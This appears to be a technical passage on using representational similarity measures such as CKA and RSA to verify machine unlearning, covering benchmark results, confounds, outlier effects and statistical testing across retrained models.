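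Over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. Distance correlation came closest to an all-round choice, ranking second for text and images and third for graphs. Skipping the preprocessing step that scales both representations to the same size raised the ranking of Procrustes distance for text and graphs but lowered it for images. All the tests use classifiers, mostly at the last hidden layer, and none includes an unlearned model.

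Later work has changed the ranking again. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four measures separate 35 image models into families by architecture and type of training. They used a statistic called $d'$:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within a family or between two families. RSA came first with 3.95, ahead of Procrustes alignment with 3.03 and linear regression with 2.02. In the ReSi ranking for images, RSA was only thirteenth. The best measure depends on the kind of difference it has to detect, and a difference in architecture is not much like a missing class. The statistic itself is useful for unlearning, though, with pairs of retrained models as the "within" group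 and pairs of one original and one retrained model as the "between" group.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report the best results yet on several ReSi tests, using new versions of CKA and distance correlation. They convert the similarities between inputs into a random walk, in which each step tends to lead to a similar input, and compare where the walks lead after several steps. One version multiplies the walks from several layers to give a single score for the whole network. This keeps structure the layers share and suppresses structure that appears in only one. That could be a disadvantage here, because Yong and colleagues found that their original and retrained classifiers differed clearly only at the last hidden layer.

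One theoretical result would make this testing less important, but it probably doesn't apply to edited models. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no units to spare, and their adjacent layers match up to a linear map, then their individual units must match as well, so loose and strict measures would agree. An edited model is unlikely to meet these conditions, because real networks have many redundant units and an unlearning method doesn't search for the smallest network that solves the task.

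### High scores without shared knowledge

Two networks can score as similar simply because they received the same pictures. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two useless networks by adding separate random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. At the first layer, the CKA between them was 0.99. The trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have had far more in common. The cause is that pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in early layers, whatever the weights are. (The demonstration used only 20 pictures, so the small-sample bias in CKA may have raised both scores.)

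Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix that the pixels explain. If $K$ holds the similarities between inputs at some layer and $K^0$ holds the similarities between the raw pictures, the corrected matrix is

$$K - \hat\alpha K^0,$$

with $\hat\alpha$ chosen by least squares. After this correction and a technical step that makes the result a valid kernel, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

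In a larger experiment, the researchers used the whole CIFAR-10 test set to compare an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a pair as identified if it scored above the range for pairs of networks with scrambled weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all the pairs, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers had scrambled the weights. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than 4%. This may be because networks trained on different datasets have little in common that deep, rather than because of a fault in the measures.

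The same effect could partly explain why even the original airplane classifier scored about 0.9 against a retrained network at early layers. A developer can check this by scoring two scrambled networks against each other on the same test pictures. If they score nearly as high at a given layer as two retrained models do, the score at that layer mostly reflects the pictures.

Two trained networks can also have a high RSA score while relying on different features of the input. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and others on copies in which the position of a single coloured pixel revealed the class. The networks trained on the copies relied entirely on the pixel, and their accuracy dropped to about chance without it. For one of these networks, the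 researchers placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the ordinary network's representations also had pixels far apart in the picture. On pictures containing the pixel, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. With other pixel arrangements the score was much lower, and on pictures without the pixel it was low for every arrangement.

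These cases were contrived. An edited classifier and its counterfactual share an architecture and most of their training data, so a coincidence on this scale is unlikely unless someone tuned the unlearning method against the similarity score. Milder coincidences are plausible. A retrained network that never learned the airplane class might group airplane pictures by whether they show blue sky. If most of the sky pictures show airliners and most of the ground pictures show small propeller planes, an edited network that still groups them by type of aircraft would produce a similar pattern. Repeating the test on pictures where aircraft type and background aren't correlated would reveal the difference.

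These measures may miss other differences whatever inputs are used. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that standard measures did not detect even fundamental changes in how a network's units are organised by what they respond to. It concludes that such measures cannot establish whether two networks share the same internal circuits.

### Picking out a known model

Another approach is to include a known model among several candidates and check whether the measure identifies it. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used this approach to test the methods neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains. The study used one of six image networks in place of brain recordings, and the candidates included a network with the same architecture, usually trained from a different random seed.

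Linear regression picked the wrong architecture at several layers. CKA always ranked the right one first, although some wrong candidates came close with only 3,000 recorded units. The margin was larger with every unit recorded, which a developer with full access to a model can do. Natural pictures worked better than textures and noise, and pictures from the web worked about as well as those from the training dataset, or better.

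CKA was much less reliable when the exact architecture was not among the candidates and only its general type had to be identified. For one target, a 34-layer ResNet, the scores of 12 other convolutional networks did not differ significantly from those of 14 transformers at 7 of the 18 recorded layers. An unlearning check resembles the easier task, where the exact architecture is among the candidates, if the counterfactual model has the same architecture and training procedure as the original.

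Han and colleagues summarise how well a measure singles out the right model with an *identifiability index*,

$$\frac{s_{\text{match}} - \bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}} + \bar s_{\text{other}}},$$

where $s_{\text{match}}$ is the score of the right candidate and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the wrong ones. For Yong and colleagues' classifiers, with a retrained network as the match and the original as the other candidate, the airplane scores of 0.80 and 0.58 give 0.16. On images of the other nine classes the index is below 0.01.

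Models are harder to tell apart when the measure fits a flexible map between them. Avitan and Golan took 20 image models and fitted a linear transformation to each so that it predicted people's judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then simulated judgements from one model at a time, refitted all 20 and checked which predicted the simulated judgements best. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated them predicted them best less than 80% of the time, because the fitted transformations made different models look alike. Regression and CCA are similarly flexible when comparing two networks, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance are much less so. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared regression with the less flexible RSA on simulated data and found neither better in every case.

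### Controls for an unlearning check

Published benchmarks can narrow the choice of measure, but they cannot show that a measure works for a particular model, layer and set of inputs. The developer can test this by running the whole procedure on models for which the right answer is known. In the table, "pass" means scoring within the range of the retrained models.

| Control model | Required result | What a wrong result would mean |
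|---|---|---|
| Retrained model with a new seed | Pass | The test would reject a perfect edit |
| Original model | Fail | The test cannot detect the target content |
| Original model with only its output head changed | Fail | The test is picking up outputs, not features |
| Deliberately damaged model | Fail | The test counts damage as forgetting |
| Models trained on increasing shares of the target content | Score in order | The score does not track how much a model learned |

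The retrained model in the first row must not have been used to set the range. Using several such models is best, because a single one may fall outside the range by chance. The first two controls gave the right result for Yong and colleagues' classifiers on airplane images, but not on images of the other classes.

The third control tests an exception that Klabunde and colleagues highlight in their survey. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. A head-only edit like Gao and colleagues' changes only that final layer, so the edited model's activations at the last hidden layer and its similarity score are exactly the same as the original's. Any other result indicates a mistake, such as recording the class scores instead of the features. For a language model, a useful variant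 is to retrain only the last few layers and confirm that the model still fails the check at the earlier layers.

Damage matters most when the developer has no counterfactual and takes low similarity to the original as a sign of success. Le and colleagues propose an unlearning score that can be used this way. Its forgetting component is one minus the CKA with the original on the forget set, or, if a retrained model is available, the CKA with that model. Adding noise to the weights would raise the first version of this component. A separate component for the retain set should penalise broad damage, but it would miss damage confined to the airplane features. The developer can simulate that case without altering the model by replacing the airplane rows of the activation matrix with random numbers of similar size. Noise in the weights is still worth testing at several strengths, since even severe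 damage can leave early-layer scores high, as Cui and colleagues found with scrambled networks.

The last control takes the most work but is also the most informative. It can follow the random-label groups in ReSi, which use random-label shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with five seeds each. For unlearning, the amounts of target content should be more closely spaced at the low end, because a model can learn a lot from a little target content, as it did from the leftover Rust in Marosi and Antal's experiment. For the classifier, the groups might train on 0, 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 airplane pictures. With five seeds per group, that requires 25 training runs. The developer should also measure how well each group recognises airplanes. If the groups with 1,000 and 5,000 pictures do equally well, a tie between their similarity scores doesn't indicate a fault in the measure.

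The results give the check a rough detection limit. Suppose networks trained on 50 airplane pictures score the same as networks retrained without any, but networks trained on 250 score clearly lower. Passing the check is then evidence that the edited model kept less than 250 pictures would teach, but it could still have kept as much as 50 would. This limit applies to content learned in ordinary training. An edit may leave content in a different form, such as a strong feature reduced to a faint one, which could be harder to detect.

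For a large language model, the changed-head and damage controls need only the original model, but the other controls need further pretraining runs. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could partly substitute for these runs, with the strongly filtered model as the reference and the weakly filtered model as the one that should pass. But the two models' training data differ slightly, so a failure would be hard to interpret. The graded control is realistic only for small models, or for content added in fine-tuning, such as the facts about fictitious authors that Kwon and colleagues used.

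## How dominant directions and outliers distort the score

A CKA score depends mostly on *dominant directions*, the few directions in activation space that account for much of the variance. If the edited and counterfactual models share these directions, the score stays high even when the edited model has kept the target content. If only one of them has a very large direction, the score can fall close to zero even though everything else matches. A few extreme inputs can have the same effect.

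### How little a small direction counts

CKA weights the match between any two directions by the product of their variances. Kang and colleagues describe it as CCA with these weights added. Suppose the original and counterfactual models share one direction with variance $k$. The original also has a second, uncorrelated direction with variance 1, which carries the target content and which the counterfactual lacks. Then

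$$\text{CKA} = \frac{k \cdot k}{\sqrt{k^2+1}\,\sqrt{k^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/k^2}}.$$

The table compares this with the normalised overlap inside Procrustes distance, which is $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$ in the same case.

| Variance of the shared direction, relative to the target direction | CKA | Procrustes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.866 |
| 9 (the four-input example) | 0.994 | 0.949 |
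| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.995 |

In every row, a linear classifier could read the target content from the original model without error, as long as there is no noise along the target content's direction. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves the general pattern behind the two columns. The effect of changing a single principal component grows with the square of that component's variance for CKA, but only in proportion to the variance for the overlap.

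Several smaller shared directions can have the same effect as one enormous one. If the models share ten directions, each with the same variance as the target direction, CKA is already 0.953.

Partial edits are even harder to judge, because halving the activations along the target direction divides the variance in that direction by four, and so the gap between CKA and 1 by about sixteen.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove a related bound for small changes of any kind. If an intervention changes a layer's centred activations from $X$ to $X+E$, then

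$$1-\text{CKA} \le \frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}$$

plus smaller terms. The terms proportional to $E$ itself cancel, which makes sense because CKA is already at its maximum when $E$ is zero.

They also compared what a linear probe and CKA could detect in the same layers. They gave language models the same queries with and without a system prompt, the instruction that precedes a user's message. In 14 models, a linear probe on the change in activations could identify which of five kinds of prompt the model had received, with accuracy above 85% at every layer and 97.8% on average, compared with 21% for guessing. CKA between the activations with and without the prompt was still between 0.88 and 1.0.

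Usama and Chang conclude that models encode some prompts, particularly those about safety, without reorganising their computation. Centring may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap between the CKA and probe results. They computed CKA over the tokens of each query, so centring would remove any shift that a prompt adds equally to every token, while a probe could still detect it. Under either explanation, a CKA score near 1 did not mean that information about the prompt was absent.

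### Why target content may be small

Content that matters to a model's behaviour could still take up little of the variance in its representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to report two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data, and used each for exactly one output, so both features mattered equally.

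In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer a linear regression could explain from each feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature around 5%. If the hard feature were the target content and the counterfactual model had only the easy one, $k$ would be about 10 and an unedited model would score about 0.995, ignoring the remaining variance.

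Learning order explains part of the difference. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share keeps growing long after they have mastered it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to come from the hard feature's several possible intermediate steps, which produce different activation patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained on the hard feature first.

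A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks output both with perfect accuracy. Hazardous biology is probably rare in pretraining text, and much of it is difficult, so it could well occupy low-variance directions. But this extrapolates from toy tasks, and nobody has measured it for real hazardous knowledge.

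The pattern also has exceptions. The small networks eventually gave the hard feature slightly more variance when trained with Adam, a common optimiser, and moderate *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects gave most variance to shape, although they learned it more slowly than colour or texture. The airplane classifier is a ResNet, so its developer should measure how much variance the target content occupies instead of assuming it is small.

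These differences in variance also affect RSA scores. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one. The two-feature networks looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature and very different from those trained on the hard one. If the hard feature is the content to be unlearned, the two-feature network corresponds to the unedited model and the easy-only network to the model never trained on that content. RSA would therefore give a high score to an edit that did nothing.

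Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar even to one another. In another comparison, networks that computed several hard features matched each other less well than they matched networks that computed several easy ones. Retrained models could likewise match poorly on difficult skills they all have, which would widen the reference distribution and make it easier for a bad edit to pass.

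Ding and colleagues deleted components from BERT with little effect on the score, and Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found the same insensitivity in brain scans. In *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, they used RSA to compare two people's responses to the same photographs, with each scan covering at least 12,000 small volumes of visual cortex. The RSA correlation stayed nearly the same when they reduced one person's data to its ten largest principal components, although a more detailed analysis found that people's responses shared structure across more than a hundred dimensions.

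### When one large difference takes over

A large direction that only one model has causes the opposite error. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyse a simple case, which they call *subset translation*. Take a representation $X$, centred as usual, and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are and move all the others a distance $c$ along one fixed direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between $X$ and the copy approaches

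$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that stayed, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the total variance of $X$ and $\gamma$ is its effective number of dimensions, defined earlier.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Centre the copy. Relative to the new mean, each input that stayed has shifted by $-(1-\rho)c$ along the direction, and each input that moved has shifted by $\rho c$. Collect the coefficients $-(1-\rho)$ and $\rho$ in a list $s$ with one entry per input.
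2. When $c$ is large, these shifts are much bigger than everything else in the copy. Its matrix of similarities between inputs therefore approaches $c^2 ss^\top$, which depends only on which inputs moved.
3. CKA ignores overall scale, so $c^2$ drops out. What remains is the cosine between $K = XX^\top$ and $ss^\top$, which is $s^\top K s / (\|K\|_F\, s^\top s)$.
4. Let $\bar x_T$ be the average in $X$ of the inputs that moved in the copy, and $\lambda_i$ the variances along the principal components of $X$. Substituting the values of $s$ gives

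$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)\,\|\bar x_S-\bar x_T\|^2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}}.$$

This equals the first formula because the two group averages, weighted by group size, sum to zero. The numerator is the variance in $X$ between the two groups of inputs. In the limit, the score therefore measures only how strongly the other model's geometry separates the inputs that moved from those that stayed.

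These steps also work when $X$ is a model retrained with a different seed rather than the same model before the shift, so the result is useful for checking an edit.

Suppose an unlearning method shifts the activations for every airplane image far along one fixed direction and leaves the activations for other images unchanged. The developer compares the edited classifier with a retrained one on equal numbers of airplanes and other images. If the difference between the two groups accounts for 10% of the retrained model's variance, and that model has nine effective dimensions, the score approaches $0.1 \times \sqrt{9} = 0.3$ as the shift grows.

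The low score is partly right, since no retrained network would place airplanes so far from everything else. But the score gives no information about the rest of the representation. An edit would score about 0.3 whether it otherwise matched the retrained model perfectly or also scrambled the features of every other class.

The limit can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a developer uses the same kind of edit to push away a language model's activations on biology texts, then tests the model on a mixture of biology and fiction. In the counterfactual model, a single component that separates biology from fiction might account for 80% of the variance, and 20 small components for 1% each. The score would then approach 0.998, regardless of what the edit had done to the differences among biology texts.

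Comparing only airplane images removes a shift that all of them share. This doesn't help if the edit shifts only the airplanes it detects, because the theorem then applies within the airplane set. If those airplanes have nothing else in common in the retrained model, the score approaches zero.

Even a moderate shift can lower CKA substantially. Suppose a representation's variance is spread evenly over 25 directions, and half the inputs' activations are then shifted along a new direction. If the two halves had the same average before the shift, and the shift is as long as a typical centred activation vector, CKA between the original and shifted representations falls from 1 to 0.62. A shift twice as long reduces it to 0.20.

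### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations on 10,000 images, then shifted the activations for one class in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

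They made these shifts by hand, so the result does not show that training would produce them. In a second experiment, they trained a network to have whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original network's. They could make all the layers look nearly identical, or as different as possible, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also arranged the scores into pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy still above 85%. On images corrupted by blur, noise and similar effects, average accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original's.

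Training one network to make its layers look alike under CKA pushed a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, although nothing in the training specified this method. These scores compare layers within one network, not an edited network with a retrained one, but an unlearning method that included CKA in its training objective would create the same pressure. A developer should therefore not judge an edit by a score that the method was trained to improve.

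A large amount of irrelevant activity can also lower the score without changing what a network knows. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) considered penalising similarity to a reference network in order to train networks that solved a task differently. A network could avoid this penalty by keeping the reference solution and adding irrelevant activity in other directions. They show that as this activity grows, CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ or less, where $m$ is the number of dimensions the solution uses and $n$ is the number of inputs.

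The paper also derives an RSA score that falls towards zero, but this appears to be a mistake. The derivation uses the cosine between uncentred RDMs, and its final expression is the average distance divided by the root-mean-square distance, which is usually not far below 1. The conclusion would hold with Pearson correlation.

This loophole is another reason not to treat low similarity to the original as a sign of success.

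### A few extreme inputs

Davari and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only a single input moves far away. With 10,000 images and 25 effective dimensions, moving one typical image far enough would reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.0005. In their experiment with real activations, the required distance was large, so one slightly unusual image should have little effect on CKA.

Extreme inputs also occur naturally. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that in very wide or deep image networks, long runs of consecutive layers had high CKA with one another. Removing the largest principal component from each layer largely eliminated this pattern, but had little effect on smaller networks, which did not show it. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced the pattern to a few inputs with very large activations.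 Removing those inputs eliminated the pattern with every kernel tested.

The pattern varied between seeds, so two retrained networks might have low similarity because each has its own extreme inputs, which would widen the reference distribution. If both had the same extreme inputs, those inputs would inflate their similarity instead.

Changing the kernel does not reliably solve the problem. A cosine kernel removes the effect of each activation vector's size, but it still groups the extreme inputs together because their vectors point in similar directions. An RBF kernel gives them low similarity to all other inputs, including one another. Davari and colleagues found that RBF CKA also fell sharply when they moved half of an artificial dataset, except with a kernel so narrow that it mostly measured very local relationships.

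### Very large activations in language models

Many language models have a few activations that are vastly larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition that counts an activation as *massive* if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), unusually large values in layer outputs occur in a few fixed units, mainly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values persist through the middle layers and shrink near the final layer.

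Very large activations can dominate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In layers with very large values, one or two principal components could account for 50 to 90% of the variance, while models without such values needed hundreds of components.

Suppose a developer records every token of many 200-token passages, and one unit has the value 8,000 at each first token and is near zero elsewhere. The variance of that unit is about 320,000. If the target content has a variance of 1,000, which is large by ordinary standards, the ratio $k$ is 320, and the absence of that content from one model lowers CKA by only about 0.000005. The score would mostly reflect that both models treat the first token differently from the others.

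Leaving out the first token removes this problem, but averaging over all tokens does not. The large value adds 80 to the average for a 100-token text and 40 for a 200-token text, so the two models would appear to agree largely because the texts differ in length. Cutting every text to the same length makes this contribution constant, and centring then removes it.

Choosing another architecture may not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside that channel. A counterfactual language model will therefore probably have them too, whatever its training data leaves out.

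*Outlier dimensions*, a different phenomenon, are units in the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs, not just for a few tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that they help models predict frequent words. Deleting them before computing a score therefore removes something the model uses as well as noise.

### Removing or equalising the largest components

The simplest remedy is to remove the largest directions from both models before scoring them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies how language models respond to altered text, finds the five units with the highest variance on the unaltered text and removes them from the activations for both the altered and unaltered text. This works because both sets of activations come from one model. Networks with different seeds have no matching units, so a developer would have to remove the largest principal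 components of each network separately.

Removing a component from only one model creates a new mismatch. In tests on synthetic data, *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that deleting a representation's leading component greatly reduced its CKA similarity to the original.

A more serious problem is that removing the largest component may hide evidence of the edit. If the edit shifted the representations of all the airplanes in one direction, that direction could be the edited model's largest component. A developer should report the score with and without the largest components, and decide before scoring the edit how many to remove. The same applies to extreme inputs, which are worth inspecting before they are discarded.

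Another option is to give every direction the same variance, as CCA does, but this also amplifies noise. In Lampinen and colleagues' two-feature network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer had to be irrelevant to the output. Equal weighting can also dilute the target content. If that content occupies one of 512 directions and the other 511 match perfectly, mean squared CCA is still 0.998.

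Gauthaman and colleagues warn that CCA can find matches between small components that arise by chance. Their alternative compares the representations one rank at a time, on inputs that played no part in the matching. The developer uses one set of inputs to find pairs of directions that vary together in the two models. On new inputs, the developer then computes

$$r_j = \frac{\text{covariance along the } j\text{th pair}}{\sqrt{\text{variance in model 1}\times\text{variance in model 2}}}$$

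and averages $r_j$ over groups of neighbouring ranks. Brain recordings also need repeated viewings to separate the response from measurement noise, but a neural network normally gives the same activations every time. The result is a curve instead of a single number. It could show that an edited classifier matches the retrained ones in its ten largest directions but not in the next hundred. This method has not yet been tested on unlearned models, and the smallest directions would need a large number of inputs.

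### Ranks and additional measures

Rank-based RSA limits the effect of extreme inputs but does not restore the weight of small directions. Among 1,000 inputs, a single extreme one affects 999 of the 499,500 distances, or 0.2%. Those distances can determine the whole score with Pearson correlation, but ranking limits how much each can count. Ranking offers much less protection when an edit moves half the inputs, because about half of the distances then change. For small directions, Gauthaman and colleagues found the same insensitivity with Spearman's coefficient, which uses ranks, as with Pearson's.

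Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, but this helps only if the measures fail in different ways. CKA and Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.99 across Usama and Chang's comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues got similarly biased RSA results when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance. Agreement between such closely related measures adds little evidence.

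Linear regression from the edited model to the original is a more useful addition, because it addresses the loophole that Qian and Pehlevan identified. If the edited model still contains the original's activations, the regression can predict them perfectly, however much irrelevant activity the edit adds. A developer should fit the regression on one set of inputs and score it on another. Good prediction on the target inputs would show that the edit had hidden the original features rather than removed them. But regression onto the whole layer gives most weight to the original's largest directions, so it can miss the loss or survival of a small one.

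### Scoring the target content directly

If the developer can label the target content, the most direct remedy is to measure only the part of the representation related to it. For the classifier, the labels might distinguish airliners from propeller planes. The developer can then apply Lampinen and colleagues' variance measure to the edited model and each retrained one, by fitting a linear regression from the labels to the activations and recording how much variance it explains on new images. If the labels explain 5% of the variance in the edited model and between 0.5% and 1% in the retrained ones, the edited model retains some of the target content, even if CKA is 0.995.

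Fitting the regression separately in each model avoids having to match directions across seeds. Projecting both models' activations onto a target direction and then computing CKA works less well, because CKA is undefined if the counterfactual has no variance along that direction, and if it has a little noise there, the score mostly reflects the noise.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that their small networks used the directions identified in the analysis. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's output for that feature without affecting its output for the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because it accounted for less of the variance. A similar intervention on an edited model could show whether a small remaining direction still affects its output.

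This approach can only find content that the developer knows to look for. It can also miss content that the model stores in a form that no linear map relates to the labels. Lampinen and colleagues dealt with that by listing every combination of the four relevant inputs, which nobody could do for hazardous biology. Before seeing the edited model's results, a developer working on a language model could instead choose several narrower distinctions within the subject to label. They could also keep the whole-layer scores to check for changes that the labels do not cover.

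## Deciding whether a difference exceeds chance

Suppose the edited classifier's average CKA with ten retrained classifiers is 0.76 on airplane pictures, while the retrained classifiers average 0.80 with one another. The gap of 0.04 could be due to something the edited classifier retained from training on airplanes, or to chance. Different pictures or retraining seeds would have given slightly different scores. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare a computational model with several people's brains, and many of their methods carry over to unlearning.

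### How neuroscientists test RSA results

The standard procedure, which Nili and colleagues built into their toolbox, correlates the computational model's RDM with each person's RDM, then runs a *signed-rank test* if there are at least 12 people. This test ranks the correlations by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. With 12 people whose correlations are all positive, the one-sided p-value is $1/2^{12}$, or about 0.0002. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) To compare two models, the toolbox runs a two-sided version of the test on the difference between their correlations in each person.

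In their example with real brain scans, Nili and colleagues had only four people, so they based their tests on variation across stimuli rather than people. *Label shuffling* reorders the rows and columns of one RDM together, so that each stimulus gets another's distances. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the correlation gets when the stimuli in the two RDMs no longer correspond. *Bootstrapping* resamples the stimuli with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the recomputed scores estimates how much the result would vary with new stimuli. Nili and colleagues warn that the basic version slightly underestimates this uncertainty.

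They also estimate a noise ceiling, the average correlation that a perfectly correct model would reach given the differences between people's RDMs. The upper bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean of everyone's RDMs. It is slightly too high because the mean includes that person's own data. The lower bound instead compares each person's RDM with the mean of everyone else's, and is slightly too low because that mean uses less data.

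Researchers still use these methods. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of 27 people with the layers of an image network, using permutation tests across people and a noise ceiling.

### Why the distances are not independent

If one of 1,000 pictures produces an unusual response, all 999 of its distances in the RDM may be large. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would treat the 499,500 distances as independent observations and greatly underestimate how much the correlation could vary by chance.

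If the 499,500 observations were independent, chance correlations between unrelated models would have a standard deviation of about 0.0014. But if half the variance in each RDM arises because some pictures are far from all the others, the standard deviation is about $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.016, eleven times larger. A correlation of 0.01 would then be within the range expected by chance, even though it would look highly significant if the observations were treated as independent.

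Shuffling or resampling whole pictures avoids this error because it keeps each picture's distances together. But a bootstrap sample contains duplicates, and the distance from a picture to its own copy is zero in every model. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, leave out these zeros because they would inflate the agreement.

### Two sources of chance at once

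A signed-rank test across people supports conclusions about other people, but only for the same stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring this restriction. They created two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on smaller random selections. Tests that accounted only for variation between people wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of cases, and the error rate rose with the number of people. This is because one model happens to do slightly better on any particular selection, and adding people makes the test more likely to detect that chance difference.

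The remedy is to resample people and stimuli together, but the obvious way of doing this overestimates the uncertainty. If both are chosen afresh, the variance of a score is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}},$$

where the last term covers measurement noise and any effects specific to one person's response to one stimulus. Resampling only people gives an estimate $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ that already includes the noise term, as does resampling only stimuli. Resampling both at once therefore counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct the estimate by combining all three bootstraps:

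$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}} = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}.$$

Substituting the components leaves each term exactly once. In their simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

Some models have adjustable parameters, such as a weight for each feature, and fitting these to the test data would inflate the score. Schütt and colleagues use *cross-validation* across both people and stimuli. They fit the parameters on some people and some stimuli, then score the model on different people and different stimuli. The result depends on how the stimuli are divided, because the score leaves out distances between stimuli in different test groups. They therefore use two random divisions for each bootstrap sample and subtract the extra variance that the division creates.

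In an unlearning check, any fitted step, such as a regression between two models, likewise needs separate retrained models as well as separate pictures.

### From brains to training runs

| In neuroscience | In an unlearning check |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | Input, such as an airplane picture |
| Person | Retrained model from its own training run |
| Computational model | Edited model |
| Similarity between people | Similarity between retrained models |
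| Measurement noise | Almost none |

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment. They trained ten nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights, and compared their RDMs for 1,000 test pictures. Accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 85.9%, but the last-layer RDMs shared on average only 44% of their variance with correlation distance, and 74% with Euclidean distance. Changing the seed reduced similarity about as much as training on completely separate pictures of the same classes, so a single retrained model is a poor reference.

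The networks differed mostly in how they arranged pictures within a class. The class averages were much more consistent, sharing 88% of their variance under correlation distance. A comparison that uses only airplane pictures depends on the less consistent within-class arrangement, so its reference distribution is likely to be wide.

Unlike brain recordings, network activations have almost no measurement noise. When a brain study's noise ceiling is far below 1, Nili and colleagues recommend better measurements. Better measurements usually can't raise low similarity among retrained models, because the models really do differ. The noise term in the variance formula still isn't zero, since a particular seed can affect the response to a particular picture.

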